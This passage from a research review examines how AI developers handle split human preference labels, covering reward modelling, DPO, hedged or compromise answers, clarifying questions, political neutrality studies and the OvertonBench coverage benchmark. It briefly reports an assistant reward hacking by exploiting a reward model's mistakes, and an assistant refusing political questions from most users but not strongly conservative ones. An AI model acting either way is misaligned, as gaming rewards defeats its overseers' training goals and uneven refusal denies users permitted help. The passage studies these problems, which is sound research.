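|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Only the accuracy difference on ChaosNLI was statistically significant, so keeping the split did no measurable harm. Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32%, but these figures give falls of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Models trained on majority labels also began to overfit sooner.

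Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also used CIFAR-10H and added a method that draws one of the annotators' votes afresh for each photograph on every pass through the data. They scored models by the average negative log-probability they assigned to the annotators' votes (lower is better). Models trained on majority labels scored 0.728, those trained on distributional labels 0.510, and those trained on freshly drawn votes 0.505. Their accuracy was 85.7%, 86.9% and 87.0%, respectively.

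When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five votes per photograph, freshly drawn votes did slightly better than distributional labels, scoring 0.560 against 0.586 (lower is better). With five training runs per setting, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Fresh votes probably did better because a share calculated from five votes is a rough estimate, and a model can fit it too closely. Liu and colleagues found an advantage for averaging, possibly because their single vote stayed fixed throughout training. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh held each drawn vote fixed for 50 passes, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669.

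Everything above concerns classifiers. The result for preference labels was less clear. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trained Llama models of three sizes on MultiPref, leaving out exact ties. The table shows their accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P.

| Model size | RewardBench, distributional | RewardBench, hard | PPE-P, distributional | PPE-P, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
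| 1 billion parameters | 44.7% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 60.4% | 59.9% |

The smallest model's RewardBench result is the best experimental evidence for dilution. Trained on about 8,000 comparisons, many of them split, the model did worse than guessing with distributional labels but better than guessing with hard labels. For the largest model, distributional labels did better than hard labels. They also did better for the smallest model on the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, by 69.1% to 64.8%, so the effect depends on the data as well as model size. The figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences may mean little.

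Benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model trained an assistant. The researchers used the three-billion-parameter reward models to train an assistant, and a stronger reward model judged its answers. With the reward model trained on hard labels, the assistant's quality soon fell because it learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Quality held up better with the reward model trained on distributional labels, even though that model scored four points lower on RewardBench. Part of the reason may be that hard labels push a reward model toward ever greater confidence, even on pairs where people are divided.

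### Reward models that can represent disagreement

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds roughly equal from a pair that divides people sharply. Distributional reward models, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues tested on jailbreak prompts, predict a range of scores for each response.

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that treats annotators' scores for a response as a bell curve and predicts its mean and variance. If an annotator's scores for A and B differ by less than 0.5, the model counts a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and a larger one counts as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences match the annotators' votes.

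Two invented pairs show what this adds. Annotators forced to choose would split 60/40 on both.

| | Pair with mild preferences | Pair with strong preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of A | 0.25 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 1 | 4 |
| Prefer A if forced to choose | 60% | 60% |
| Significantly prefer A | 11% | 45% |
| Tie | 37% | 10% |
| Significantly prefer B | 4% | 27% |

Zhang and colleagues tested how often each model predicted individual annotators' choices and how well it detected divisive pairs, which are those with significant preferences in both directions. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5.

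| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | not applicable | not applicable | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model used every vote and still matched the majority-label baseline on accuracy, which counts against the dilution claim. It was also much better at detecting divisive pairs. The model's detection score of 0.615 is still modest, and a developer who relied on it would miss many divisive pairs and flag many that are not divisive.

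Plural labels did less well with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Training it on every vote instead of the majority label lowered accuracy on MultiPref from 0.663 to 0.648 and did not improve detection. With 500 test pairs, some of that drop could be chance, and accuracy rose from 0.669 to 0.675 for a model that predicted HelpSteer2 ratings directly. Even so, developers who keep every vote but leave the model unchanged may lose a little accuracy and gain little in return.

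The classifier in the last row predicts what share of annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive when it predicts many 1s and many 5s. This approach detected disagreement best but lowered accuracy by about two points. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark in which a language model grades other models' answers. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the grading model ranked the complying answer higher every time. Finding such prompts is a practical use of plural labels that requires no change in the assistant's behavior.

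Some researchers use several reward functions instead of one function with a variance, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

### Why variance is hard to learn from comparisons

If annotators can only choose A or B, no amount of data can distinguish the two invented pairs above. The forced choice depends only on the ratio of the average lead to its standard deviation, which is the same for both pairs because every number in the strong-preference pair is four times its counterpart in the mild one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves more generally that predicted votes stay the same if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number is added to all the means. The model of Zhang and colleagues partly avoids this problem because its cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 give the scores a fixed scale.

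The paper's own solution is to ask two extra questions about each response by itself, namely whether its quality exceeds a low bar and whether it exceeds a high one. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the standard normal values corresponding to the shares of people who say yes to each. For bars at $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the standard deviation $s$ and mean $r$ are

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

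Suppose one bar is at −1 and another at 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low bar and 16% place it above the high one, the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so opinions are more divided.

Adding these questions raised the three-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy on MultiPref to as much as 82.1%, from 73.2% for a model with a variance but no bars. No people answered the extra questions. For the 82.1% result, the answers came from an existing reward model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's judgment.

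A 60/40 split can also reflect passing inconsistency, lasting disagreement or hidden indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish the three. The differences appear only when developers ask the same person twice or let people decline to choose, as these three invented populations show.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would decline to choose |
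|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% don't mind and toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives half of their measure of lasting disagreement. Telling the three populations apart matters for dilution because each calls for different treatment. A developer might average away the inconsistency in the first, adapt to users in the second and ask for more detail in the third. Saravanan and colleagues could reliably tell such cases apart in simulations, but they used 512 anonymous votes per comparison, plus the repeated and optional votes, while MultiPref has only four. Repeated questions are also less informative when people remember their previous answer.

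Other work finds similar limits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from how much attention they paid and what they pick by default, and that neither a larger model nor more of the same data would help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. It assumes that people weigh the options until their leaning towards one passes a threshold. Under that assumption, response times make it possible to recover the population's average preference when choices alone would not.

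### When only unanimous votes are usable

The most serious version of the dilution worry comes from a theorem by Shirali and colleagues. With more than three types of annotator, training the policy directly on annotators' votes is guaranteed to reach the highest average value only if it leaves out every comparison on which the types disagree.

Two types are enough to see where the difficulty lies. Suppose they value A over B by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Unanimous votes reveal the sum of these numbers, and so the average, but for split votes

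$$\frac{P(\text{only type 1 chooses } A)}{P(\text{only type 2 chooses } A)} = e^{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}$$

Split votes therefore reveal how far apart the types are, and a policy trained towards the average has nowhere to store that information.

For $n$ types, the unanimous-votes method is DPO with the score gap implied by the policy multiplied by $n$. It can waste most of the data because it uses only comparisons on which all types agree. If each type independently picks A 60% of the time, three types agree on 28% of comparisons, five on 9% and ten on 0.6%. The test on Llama-3-8B avoided this loss by redrawing the simulated votes on each comparison until all three types agreed, which would not be possible with human annotators.

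The theorem is a problem for one combination of goals, but it doesn't favour hard labels. A majority verdict also fails to identify the response with the highest average value, and it discards the size of the split. The theorem doesn't rule out training a separate reward model for each type of annotator and averaging their scores, which uses every vote. The developer can then relabel the data with the averaged scores and run DPO, but must know each annotator's type.

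Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to derive a less demanding option, an approximate correction to DPO. In a small simulation with 40 prompts and three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured alternatives with a higher average value.

### Cleaner votes or more of them

Plural labels most plausibly dilute the training signal when the split comes from mistakes. If one vote in five is a random click, a unanimous comparison becomes 90/10 and a 60/40 comparison becomes 58/42. Every label's initial pull on the model weakens by a fifth. Majority voting corrects most of these errors when people would otherwise agree, since a panel of five gets the 90/10 comparison wrong less than 1% of the time. A hard label is therefore often more accurate than a split one on a question with one right answer.

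Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that developers should remove such noise before they interpret disagreement. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study to find out whether explaining the task better makes disagreements disappear. How developers should treat the remaining disagreement depends on the task. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is an error to fix. Some disagreement about an ambiguous image is reasonable. Disagreement about a question such as whether a text is sexist reflects annotators' own experiences and beliefs and is worth keeping.

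They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one case they retell, researchers refined their definitions of television violence until annotators agreed closely. The resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgment few viewers would share.

Plural labels also cost money. With a fixed budget of $N$ votes, a developer can collect $k$ votes on each of $N/k$ comparisons. Let $B$ be the variance in average pull between comparisons and $W$ the average variance between votes on the same comparison. The variance of the overall pull is then

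$$\frac{kB + W}{N}$$

For a fixed number of votes, the training signal is least noisy when each comparison gets one vote ($k = 1$). An extra vote on an old comparison reduces only the voting noise, whereas a vote on a new comparison also adds a new prompt. Because single votes give the same average gradient as distributional labels, a model can learn from population-level disagreement even if no comparison has more than one vote.

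Experiments on related problems suggest the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated annotation budgets and found that spreading votes across items beat concentrating them in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14. Further votes on the same item also had diminishing value. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the next by 0.221. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that human evaluations ranked competing systems more stably when $n$ documents were rated once than when half as many were rated twice.

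One vote per comparison is not enough when a developer needs to know which comparisons divide people, and a handful gives only a rough idea. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) varied the number of annotators per item from 3 to 100 and found that the number needed depends on which success measure the developer chooses. Singh and colleagues say that data with several votes per item is scarce largely because the field has standardized on single labels. A reasonable compromise, following the design Saravanan and colleagues have in mind, is to collect single votes on most comparisons and have annotators answer more than once on a smaller subset.

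## Giving one hedged or middle answer

Perhaps the most obvious response to a split vote is to give everyone the same moderate answer. People use "hedging" for at least four ways of doing this. The table shows a possible answer of each kind to the streets prompt, which asks whether the city should expand car-free streets.

| Behaviour | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Compromise | Close a few more streets to cars, but only at weekends. |
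| Qualified answer | Expand, provided that buses and disabled drivers keep access. |
| Non-committal answer | It depends on what the city values most. |
| Clarifying question | Do you mean shopping streets or residential ones? |

A compromise gives each side part of what it wants, while a qualified answer takes one side and lists exceptions. A non-committal answer leaves the decision to the user. A clarifying question only postpones the answer until the assistant knows more.

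A hedged or middle answer isn't automatically neutral, because people also disagree about hedging. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a 60/40 split between people who want direct answers and people who want caveats. Adding caveats to every answer would satisfy only the 40%.

### When a compromise beats taking a side

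Suppose each person gets a value of 1 from their own side's answer, 0 from the other side's and $m$ from a compromise. A 60/40 split gives the following results.

| Answer | Average value | Value to the worse-off side |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 |
| Compromise | $m$ | $m$ |

The compromise has the highest average only if $m$ is above 0.6, the majority's share. With a 90/10 split, the compromise would therefore have to give people more than 90% of the value of their favourite answer. A developer who cares most about the worse-off side would accept any $m$ above zero.

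The value of $m$ depends heavily on the prompt. For the necklace prompt, a 120-word answer might suit each camp nearly as well as its favourite answer. For the game prompt, an assistant could discuss the design in general terms and leave out the details of the coup, but that might disappoint the designer and still bother the people who wanted a refusal.

A distributional label contains no information about $m$, because the annotators compared only A and B. Adding the compromise to the comparisons does not show how large $m$ is if people always vote for the response they value more. A's supporters all choose A over the compromise, and B's supporters all choose the compromise over A, so the compromise loses to A by 60 to 40 whether $m$ is 0.1 or 0.9. To learn how good the compromise is, developers need ratings or some other measure of how strongly people feel.

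### A middle answer that few people want

Ordinary training can also make the opposite mistake of favouring a compromise that most people value little, which Shirali and colleagues call mediocrity promotion. In their example, three equally common types of user prefer summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
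| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Types A and B value a medium summary only a quarter as much as their favourite. DPO still ranks it first, because it orders responses by Borda count. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, type A picks medium over long only 5% of the time, but types B and C each do so 73% of the time. Medium therefore gets 50.3% of the votes against long and the same share against short, while short and long tie.

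Type C decides the outcome with a mild preference. Without this group, medium would get just 39% of the votes against either alternative.

A lead of about 0.6 percentage points matters here because training should have made medium summaries much rarer. Suppose the reference policy produces the three lengths equally often and the penalty for drifting from it is weak ($\lambda = 0.1$). A model trained with DPO then produces medium summaries 36% of the time, slightly more than before training, whereas training on the average values would cut that to under 2%. If people always voted for the length they valued more, medium would win both contests by two to one, and the DPO-trained model would produce it almost every time.

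Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning valued each of the four answers. The Borda count ranked the answer one step above "not at all likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value, and was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no leaning.

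Gârbacea uses the similar phrase "preference mediocrity" for training on pooled preferences, which she compares to making shoes in a single size. However, she expects pooled training on her 60/40 example to produce direct answers, which is exactly what the majority wants. Pooling produces bland answers in some cases and one-sided answers in others, depending on how people vote and which responses developers show them. No one has checked in either case whether the middle answer is worth having.

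### Why clarifying questions score badly

When people disagree because a prompt is vague, asking a clarifying question can work better than any middle answer. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about "football" mean soccer and 40% mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies 60% of them, and there is no sport in between that would satisfy both groups. If the assistant asks which one they mean, it can satisfy nearly everyone, but only after an extra exchange. If a satisfying answer is worth 1 and the extra exchange reduces that value by $c$, asking gives an average value of $1 - c$, which beats guessing when $c$ is below 0.4. With a 95/5 split, $c$ would have to be below 0.05, so the assistant should usually just answer.

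Automated evaluation can discourage assistants from asking for clarification even when it would help. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort responses to underspecified prompts from a public dataset into those that gave several possible answers and those that asked for clarification. A language model judge gave the multi-answer responses an average score of 8.48 out of 10 and the clarifying questions 6.94. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, the researchers found six cases where one of the competing models had asked for clarification on a vague prompt. Its response lost in five of them.

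Six cases are few, and the two groups of scored responses may have differed in quality. Still, a gap of 1.54 points could have a large effect if developers used such scores as rewards. If a model initially asked a question half the time and gave several answers the other half, training on those two scores would reduce its questions to about 18% of responses with $\lambda = 1$, and to about 4% with $\lambda = 0.5$. This would happen whether or not it left users better off. Developers who only use the judge to choose between finished models would also tend to reject the ones that ask.

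Human annotators may have the same bias. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators usually judge only the assistant's next reply. Judged that way, a direct answer looks complete even if it rests on a guess, and a clarifying question looks like no answer.

They address this by delaying the judgment. Each annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the assistant's next response and only then decides whether the exchange produced what they wanted. Developers choose the response that worked for the most annotators and break ties in favour of the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. This method uses disagreement directly, since a question scores well when it lets the assistant satisfy people who meant different things.

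Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the idea on three small open models, using simulated users and factual questions that often had several correct answers. Delayed labels improved F1, which measures how well a system finds the expected answers and avoids wrong ones, by 4–5% over ordinary labels. They also made the models about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. Real users may lose patience sooner than simulated ones, and factual questions are easier to clarify than disputes about values. For example, a user who asks whether the city should expand car-free streets may already have asked a clear question.

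*SpeakRL* (2025) rewards clarifying questions directly. A model judge gives 1 for a relevant and specific question and 0 for a poor question or none. On its own, this reward would encourage an assistant to ask questions even when the request is clear, so developers have to balance it against a reward for completing the task.

### How people receive neutral answers

For political questions, there is now fairly good evidence that many people accept an answer that doesn't take their side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 people in the United States rate responses on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. Some responses argued for one side. Others, which the researchers called balanced, gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

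| Response | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the reader's side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues for the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of $m$. If people value their own side's answer at 1 and the other side's at 0, the balanced response is worth about 0.78 to both groups. So it would have a higher average value than the majority's answer unless the majority were larger than about 78%.

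Balanced responses of this kind set out both positions, so a true compromise might do better or worse than this estimate. Balanced responses also did worse than average on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side, and on cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who objected to seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Still, participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of balanced responses, compared with 14% of one-sided ones.

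Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied more conventional hedging. They collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 Americans on the output of 24 models. When they prompted models to be neutral, the models expressed more ambivalence and users saw less political slant, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall writes in Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral responses best, but Stray and colleagues found that people slightly preferred their own side. The studies used different responses and questions, so they don't settle whether people prefer neutrality or their own side, but both suggest that an assistant loses little approval by being neutral.

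However, low slant alone does not make an answer good. As Stray and colleagues note, a refusal may have no slant and still satisfy nobody. Assistants can also refuse some users more often than others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several assistants with questions about abortion while varying the user's stated political identity. One assistant took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97% of all other users. Assistants that refused most questions still shifted towards the user's politics when they answered.

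The audit also shows why an average near the middle is poor evidence of moderation. GPT's answers to strongly conservative users averaged out to the middle but were a mix of liberal, neutral and conservative, so a developer who checked only the average could mistake them for consistently moderate answers.

### Neutrality in users' own writing

A hedged answer is easier to defend when users want information than when they want help expressing an opinion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to have access to GPT-4o-mini, and the other 45 wrote without a language model. Of the 55, 27 relied heavily on the model, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among them than among those who wrote unaided.

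This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to 51% would count. It does not mean that 70% of writers changed their stance, although a sentence in the paper's introduction could suggest this. The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the essays as for, against or neutral.

A more serious problem is that the researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the headline figure leaves out the 28 light users, whose essays were similar to those written without a model. The study therefore gives some reason to think that heavy use makes essays more neutral, but it can't separate that effect from differences between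 the writers.

Heavy users were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, but they found the essays less creative and much less in their own voice. Developers who asked only about satisfaction when collecting preference data would have missed this loss.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the self-selection problem in a second experiment, where three models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did in their own revisions, and moved different essays in the same direction. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

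The revised essays tended towards support for self-driving cars, so models don't always pull writing towards neutrality. In both experiments, though, users' essays became more alike. Neither experiment tested whether training on merged preference labels causes this, and the researchers offer that only as a possible explanation. But the results suggest that hedging by default should have limits. An assistant that stays neutral when someone asks for its view on car-free streets should still be able to help that person write a forceful letter to the council.

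### Compromises that the disputants help to write

Developers who write a compromise themselves have to guess how much each side will value it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) let the people who disagree judge and revise the compromise. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. They tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

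The system works as follows:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements.

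Unlike ordinary RLHF, this procedure keeps each person's predicted preferences separate until a stated voting rule combines them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* attributes the high level of endorsement more to this simulated election than to the drafting model.

In one experiment, participants in 75 groups preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a financial incentive, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. The system's statements were about 20% longer, but participants' endorsement of them was still stronger when the researchers adjusted for length.

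Deliberation also changed people's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, which rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't seem to explain the change. Human mediators' winning statements had a similar effect, which suggests that the process matters more than the AI.

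A compromise could still be the majority's view in softer language. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by using a text-analysis model to place opinions and statements on a scale between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 representative participants, opinions moved somewhat in a common direction on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit.

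These are averages, so a minority could still lose out. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore proposes a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most.

Other critics doubt that the system produces real common ground. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine aren't deliberating, and that the researchers didn't measure trust, empathy or respect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues more narrowly that participants' rankings cannot show whether they reasoned their way to agreement or the model found wording that nobody minded. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the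 goal of deliberation.

The wording explanation does not easily account for all of the results, since participants also changed their answers to separate questions about the issues. But they answered right after the session, so the change could reflect a passing wish to agree. Measuring their opinions again months later would help distinguish this from a lasting change. Tessler and colleagues also reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of their remaining disagreement.

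A public assistant can't take its users through a 15-minute procedure each time someone asks about car-free streets. Developers could hold sessions on common contested questions and reuse the resulting statements, but this would lose part of what made the statements acceptable. The participants endorsed statements that drew on their own opinions and criticisms, and later users would have contributed neither.

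## Presenting several views in one answer

An assistant can set out the main views side by side in one answer instead of looking for a middle position. This is called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If this works, developers don't have to choose one side when preferences split 60/40, but they still have to decide which views belong in the answer.

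### What counts as a reasonable view

Sorensen and colleagues build the idea from four definitions.

- **Correct answer:** one that people can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept.
- **Reasonable answer:** one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. Developers may add restrictions, for example to exclude unsafe answers.
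- **Overton window:** the set of all reasonable answers to a question.
- **Overton-pluralistic response:** one that contains or combines every answer in the window.

A hedge such as "It depends on what the city values most" tells a user that people disagree about car-free streets, but not what any of them think. Automated graders can miss the difference between a hedge and an answer that presents several views. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two models as graders of political even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes accepted responses that only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude judged the same responses to lack even-handedness.

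Wu and Bodhwani propose scoring a response on coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the window's views that appear in the response, and validity is the share of the response's views that belong to the window. They imagine a survey on the streets prompt that finds three views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access. Four possible replies would score as follows.

| Reply | Coverage | Validity |
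|---|---|---|
| It depends on what the city values most | 0 | Undefined |
| Expand, with exemptions for disabled drivers | 1/3 | 1 |
| All three views, each with its main reason | 1 | 1 |
| All three views, plus two that nobody holds | 1 | 3/5 |

The last row shows that coverage isn't enough, because a model can raise it just by listing more views, including ones it has made up.

### How OvertonBench measures coverage

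The most thorough test so far is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built from the judgments of 1,208 people in the United States. The test has 60 questions, 15 on political issues and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. It works as follows:

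1. Participants write a short statement of their own opinion.
2. They read responses from eight models and rate how well each one represents their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They vote on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. An algorithm groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
5. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4.

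For a question with $K$ groups, where $\bar{R}_k$ is the average rating from group $k$ and $w_k$ is that group's share of the participants,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\bar{R}_k \geq 4], \qquad \text{weighted coverage} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathbf{1}[\bar{R}_k \geq 4]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across questions.

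One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The participants formed six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the 61% who wanted stricter laws and another 5% who wanted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the groups.

Across all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

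| | Each group counts equally | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Individual models | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.53 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| One group per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (the largest group) |

The pooled row counts a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight models covered it. Even then, almost a third of the viewpoints were missing. The last row shows a hypothetical model that satisfies only the largest group on every question. Its weighted score would be 0.524, and only one real model, DeepSeek V3, did better.

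These scores measure the share of groups a model covered, so a model that missed three-fifths of the groups may have missed a much smaller share of public opinion. The political questions averaged 9.6 groups of about six people, and some groups had only one member. On a question about gay conversion therapy, three models covered just two of the 13 groups, for a score of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82% of the participants. o4-mini covered five groups and scored 0.38, but its coverage of participants was only five percentage points higher. A poster for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* shows a group of 49 people and a group of three on a question about carbon emissions, and the unweighted score counts them equally.

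The groups reflect real differences. Participants approved 85% of the statements written by others in their own group, compared with 49% of those from outside it. Still, approval of nearly half the outside statements suggests that many of the viewpoints overlap.

The ranking also depends partly on the cut-off of 4. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried lower cut-offs, down to 3.6, the same three models stayed at the top, so that part of the ranking is fairly secure. The order further down is less secure, because the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means that about five of the 28 pairs of models changed places.

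Newer models have not clearly done better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored them without a new survey by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated their answers to the 15 political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. In an earlier check, the same method overestimated one model's score by 0.10, so the differences among the top three mean little, but Gemini 3 Pro's low score is harder to attribute to error in the method.

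These prompts didn't reveal the user's opinion. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models cover fewer views when a prompt reveals it.

### Why neutral answers can score badly

Developers have mostly measured political neutrality instead of coverage, and a model can score well on neutrality while covering few viewpoints. According to Fortune (2025), Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's tests of even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats requests from opposing sides equally well. The same model covered only about a third of the viewpoints on OvertonBench's political questions.

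Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models' coverage of viewpoints with the perceived-slant ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic or centrist answer that leaves out minority views.

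However, the comparison used only seven models and 15 questions. With seven models, a correlation of −0.41 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.89 to 0.50, so it could easily be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, the scoring rule might partly explain it. In this invented example, two groups rate two responses.

| Response | Rating from group 1 | Rating from group 2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
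| Argues for group 1's view | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1/2 |
| Sets out both views | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

The one-sided response scores higher because it fully satisfies one group, while the balanced response falls just short of satisfying either. A similar effect may have helped o4-mini, which had the highest coverage on the political questions but ranked as the second most slanted model. Its answer on carbon emissions represented only the majority, who wanted regulation. A developer who trained a model to maximize this score could reward answers that take the majority's side. Reporting the average ratings alongside the score would make one-sided answers easier to notice.

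### Whether ordinary training already does this

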